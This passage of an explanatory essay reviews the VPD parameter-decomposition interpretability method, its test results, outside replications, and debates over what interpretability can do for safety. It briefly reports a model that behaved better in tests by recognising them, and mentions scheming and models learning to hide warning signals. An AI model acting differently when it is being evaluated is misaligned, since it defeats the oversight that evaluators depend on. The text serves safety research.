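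To test whether the subcomponents are useful, the team edited one by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced the direction it writes with the one for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, the team trained small add-ons to the same weight matrix (LoRA adapters). An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less, so ordinary training was the better way to change the model when there were enough examples. The edit shows that at least one subcomponent has the function its label describes, though the team described the task as cherry-picked because the model happened to have several subcomponents just for emoticons.

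### How much of the model the pieces capture

The team ran the model on its subcomponents, without the remainder, to measure what was lost. One of their measures is "pretraining compute recovered". A value of 10% means the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

| What runs | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
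| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The roughly 205 subcomponents that VPD marks as important at a token therefore account for the model's basic abilities, but not for much of what it learned later in training. The team pointed out that a large SAE on one layer of GPT-4 recovered 10%, while VPD replaced almost the whole model. The comparison favours VPD, but it is loose because the two models differ so much in size and training.

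The decomposition fails under sufficiently optimised adversarial ablation. After 20 steps of optimisation, the model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, rising to 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. Switching off every weight matrix in the model gives about 67. Ablating certain combinations of subcomponents that VPD classes as unimportant can therefore severely disrupt the output. The team doesn't want complete robustness, for the reason about noise, but it suspects that much more is achievable and doesn't know how much is enough. This matters because VPD is meant to produce explanations of single inputs that add up to an explanation of the whole model, which works only if the unused parts can be ignored.

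VPD's subcomponents are simple, but it also relies on a complex rule for when each one matters. The network that predicts their causal importance has about 540 million parameters, going by its listed dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

The team's graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but not how they combine inside the model's nonlinear functions, so even with a perfect set of subcomponents, nobody could run the model from the graph alone. The team also said it has no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and that its current penalties are stand-ins for one.

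### The comparison with transcoders

In its first comparison, the team replaced all four of the model's MLP layers (the layers between the attention layers) with either VPD's subcomponents or transcoders. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less, and this held for three ways of counting parts. However, the test measured the model's output, which VPD had been trained on, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce activations.

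When the team also trained the transcoders on the output, the best ones overtook VPD. One type raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some were trained with the original model's activations as input, and others with activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. Swapping these conditions made the increase in loss 3 to 20 times larger, and in one case it reached about 3. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition.

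Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each layer does. The team had found the same weakness in end-to-end SAEs two years earlier, and it is a better argument for VPD than the first comparison. But transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust and did best when the test replaced only one layer.

To compare interpretability, the team showed a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent or latent, plus one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD did better than transcoders trained on the output, and about as well as those trained on activations provided that the team ignored importance scores below 0.1.

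### An outside test on larger models

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai of the University of Florida posed a more serious challenge in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They tested VPD on one weight matrix each from GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, using a similar odd-one-out test with a chance score of 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT2-small but only 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring low importance scores didn't help. A version of an ordinary transcoder scored higher than VPD on all three models, with 0.54, 0.29 and 0.60 respectively.

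They also tried removing the subcomponents that most affected a chosen SAE feature, to see whether other features stayed the same. With VPD, this was usually no more precise than removing subcomponents at random.

The Florida team was promoting its own method, which scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. It learns a single sparse code that describes the activations and switches pieces of the weight matrix on and off. It also trains those pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD learns from changes in the model's final output. Adding that local training signal to VPD raised its odd-one-out scores slightly, to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24.

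This result is not conclusive. VPD needs careful tuning, and a rival team may not have found the best settings. Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, while Braun's team had used about 13 billion, although for a whole model. The editing test also measures success by SAE features, which suits methods built around activations. The Florida method drops the requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and survive ablation in any combination, both of which VPD was designed to meet. Its high scores show that its pieces are easier to interpret, but not that they are closer to the model's own mechanisms.

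Still, VPD's results on the larger models were close to chance, and Braun's team has not published a whole-model decomposition of that size for comparison. The most successful method in the test reintroduced activations to decide how to divide the weights.

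## What Braun has said interpretability can do for safety

Braun has written little on his own about how interpretability could make AI safer. Of the fifteen posts on his LessWrong page by the end of June 2025, he was the sole author of only four, and one of those just collects his short comments. The question comes up in passing in two posts from 2025 and a comment thread from 2026. The more specific claims come from a paper he co-wrote and from his colleagues, mainly Sharkey.

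### Speeding up the research

In June 2025, Braun published *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. He thinks a shortage of good ideas is the main limit on research on existential risk from AI. A year earlier, he had believed that making safety research ten times faster would take AI so capable that it would very likely seize control. He had since realised how much time researchers spend on work that moderately capable AI could do.

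His example was parameter decomposition. The team would test its current method on toy models by running sweeps, training many times with different settings. They then studied the metrics and graphs to work out what was going wrong, and either ran more sweeps or designed a new loss function. With more than 20 possible loss functions and training adjustments, one huge sweep would have taken too long to run and analyze. An automatic search for the best setting wouldn't have been enough either, because the team wanted to know how the settings affected the results and each other.

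Braun suggested giving this loop to a large group of AI agents. Each agent would do only a few rounds, because he expected the models of the time to go off track after that. Researchers would review a selection of the results and decide what to explore next. He expected the biggest gain from rounds that needed only sweeps and clear metrics. Designing good loss functions was probably too hard for those models, but one of their suggestions might still give a researcher the right idea.

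Braun estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tools, with no improvement in the models themselves, could make this research 3 to 5 times faster than it had been a year earlier. Somewhat more capable models that were still safe could raise that to 10 times. He didn't want companies to push AI capabilities until they were very useful for alignment and then stop, because momentum makes stopping harder.

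A commenter agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on tedious work but didn't think this work was easy to automate. They expected better infrastructure and search methods to help more than handing work to agents.

Two months later, Braun lowered his estimate to 1.5–2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the metrics were harder to interpret. The team also spent more of its effort thinking about which variants made sense. Braun stood by the higher figure for the earlier work but said he had generalised too far from it. The lower figure is more relevant to safety because a safety method has to work on real models.

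Nobody can check either forecast directly, because both were about better tools alone and the models have improved a lot since. But his team's experience in 2026 fits his description of which work AI would speed up. Bushnaq wrote that year that some of their work had become much faster, and guessed that the gains were especially large for experiments in ambitious interpretability. He could fairly reliably leave agents to run small investigations with clear goals, and they occasionally produced a good idea, though he still thought they had poor research taste. Writing papers had hardly sped up, so the team wasn't publishing more often. These are one researcher's impressions, and he gave no figure for the overall speedup, but they make the commenter's doubts about automation look too pessimistic.

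### Research under strict security

Braun was less hopeful in a January 2025 post on security at AI companies. He thought people in the field greatly underestimated how much research would slow down if companies protected their models well enough to stop theft by states. He wrote that general theories of intelligence and alignment are scarce and may remain so for several years, so most safety work will probably consist of testing the most capable model available. Such testing requires wide access to the model, which strict security rules out.

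He thought strict security measures might especially hinder interpretability research, because a company may not let researchers export large amounts of data from an experiment in case the data reveal too much about the weights. The measures would also limit the use of the newest models as research assistants, reducing the speedups he predicted in June. He still considered them well worth taking.

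Parameter decomposition would be especially hard to use under such rules, although Braun didn't discuss this. Its pieces add up to the network's weights, so anyone who took a complete decomposition out of a secure system would also be taking the model. Outside researchers would probably have to work inside a company's secure systems to use the method on its best models.

### Uses claimed for parameter decomposition

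In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues name two practical goals that are hard to reach with activation-based methods. One is to edit a model's weights with precise, predictable effects. The other is to predict how a model will behave on kinds of input that researchers haven't studied. Both would help with safety, since developers want to remove dangerous behaviour without side effects and can't test a model on everything it will encounter.

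The evidence for editing is modest. The team's main demonstration was the emoticon edit, which ordinary training beat when it had enough examples. The team also removed subcomponents in a few simpler tests, and the effects matched what those subcomponents appeared to do. After "The princess lost", removing one that carries information about femaleness changed the model's top prediction from "her" to "his". In another test, the text had an open angle bracket followed by "u , v", and the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents left the information that a bracket was open but mostly removed the information about which kind, so this probability fell to 0.046 and the probability of other closing marks, such as a round bracket, rose.

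There is less evidence that interpretability can predict a model's behaviour. While studying the bracket example, the team noticed that the parts of the model that fetch information about the bracket didn't seem to depend on the comma, so they asked whether the model would also predict a closing bracket right after "u". The closing bracket was its top prediction there, with a probability of 0.119. The team did learn something about the model's behaviour from its mechanism, but the new input was only a shorter version of the old one.

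Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is much harder, as a thought experiment in the paper illustrates. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, each built to give the right output for that text and marked as unneeded for all others. This lookup table would reproduce the model's output on every training text but would be useless for predicting its behaviour on new ones. VPD's ablation tests are meant to rule out such lookup tables, so its failures under strong adversarial ablation are a direct reason for caution about using it to predict behaviour on new texts.

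Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest using the method to study training. Each training step changes the weights, so researchers could describe each step as strengthening, weakening or modifying known subcomponents, and perhaps see what the model is learning. They could also decompose only the weight changes from fine-tuning. The paper left both ideas for future work, and Bushnaq published an exploration of fine-tuning with parameter decomposition the following month.

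Sharkey has talked more directly about safety. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said his team at Apollo had hoped to detect deception by looking inside models instead of relying on their outputs. Apollo then decided to focus on evaluations, which test how models behave, and he, Braun and Bushnaq moved to Goodfire to continue their work. According to the episode's notes, deception might appear in many activation directions that would be hard to identify as one concept using an SAE, while parameter decomposition might isolate the function itself. Also according to the notes, parameter decomposition could make it easier to remove a capability from a model, because researchers could directly change the weights responsible.

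Sharkey, not Braun, also endorsed a reader's suggestion to use APD for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model reaches its output by an unusual internal route. He said he would "be excited by work that uses APD" this way. The idea makes sense because an unusual combination of components might stand out. But the papers on the team's three methods report no experiments on anomaly detection, deception or removing dangerous capabilities.

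### Does safety need full understanding?

Parameter decomposition is a form of ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped found the field, once hoped for this too. Robert Wiblin wrote in the introduction to an interview with Nanda that he now considers the most ambitious version "probably dead".

Nanda and his team argued for a different approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They want researchers to work directly on problems that matter for safety and to treat interpretability as one source of useful tools. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's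 activations linked to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to understand the model's whole algorithm, and they used a direction in activation space, the type of object Braun's team had moved away from.

The team also regretted how it had studied SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active latents, and learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more from testing them on practical tasks. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE latents would work better on new kinds of data, which was mostly false. Nanda and his colleagues therefore recommend "proxy tasks", measurable tasks where success would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal. They accept that the ambitious approach might still work with more time, and they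 don't want all work on it to stop.

Much of this criticism applies to VPD. Braun's team has mainly judged it by how few subcomponents it needs and how well they preserve the model's output, much as Nanda's team judged SAEs, though the emoticon edit was more like a proxy task.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming. He also argued that future AI will probably look very different from current models, and researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

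Gao named APD and SPD among the promising approaches. As evidence of progress, he cited a well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour that involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team could now explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models specially trained to be interpretable. He admitted that every existing method still scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, and that full understanding may be impossible.

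One commenter argued that AI systems contain far too much detail for a person to hold in mind, and that being certain about even one answer would mean ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter asked how researchers' work would differ from pragmatic interpretability if they settled for less certainty. The VPD paper gives this objection some support, since its explanation of a single word, "her", needed 150 subcomponents and was still incomplete.

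Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that pragmatic methods often find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which encourages models to hide whatever triggers the signal. Developers who understood the cause could fix the problem itself, which might be harder for a model to evade. Nanda's side has better evidence from current models, but that evidence can't settle the disagreement because Gao's argument is mainly about future ones.

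In a 2026 thread, Braun said he wished the typical safety researcher would take on more ambitious problems, and he thanked people who had taken such risks even when their work hadn't succeeded. A critic replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall because its researchers could have done something more useful. The critic wished they had become pragmatic earlier or been more careful about claiming progress.

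Braun answered that they probably disagreed about how much more valuable ambitious work is than incremental work. He defined ambitious work as attempts to solve fundamental problems that could greatly improve people's ability to control or guide AI. He counted "some mech interp" as ambitious, but described applying SAEs to a new problem or slightly improving them as incremental. He also saw high value in narrow research, especially for people new to the field. He didn't explain how parameter decomposition would lead to better control.

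Bushnaq has been more specific, and more doubtful about the payoff. He described a plan to use parameter decomposition to break a language model into pieces, have AI agents rewrite each piece as a short conventional program, and reassemble the programs. In 2026, he and his colleagues began trying this on the early layers of Qwen 1.7B, a model about 25 times the size of the one in the VPD paper. He thought it might work on larger models fairly soon, but doubted that anyone could turn the resulting insight into an alignment method for superintelligent AI without a lot more time.
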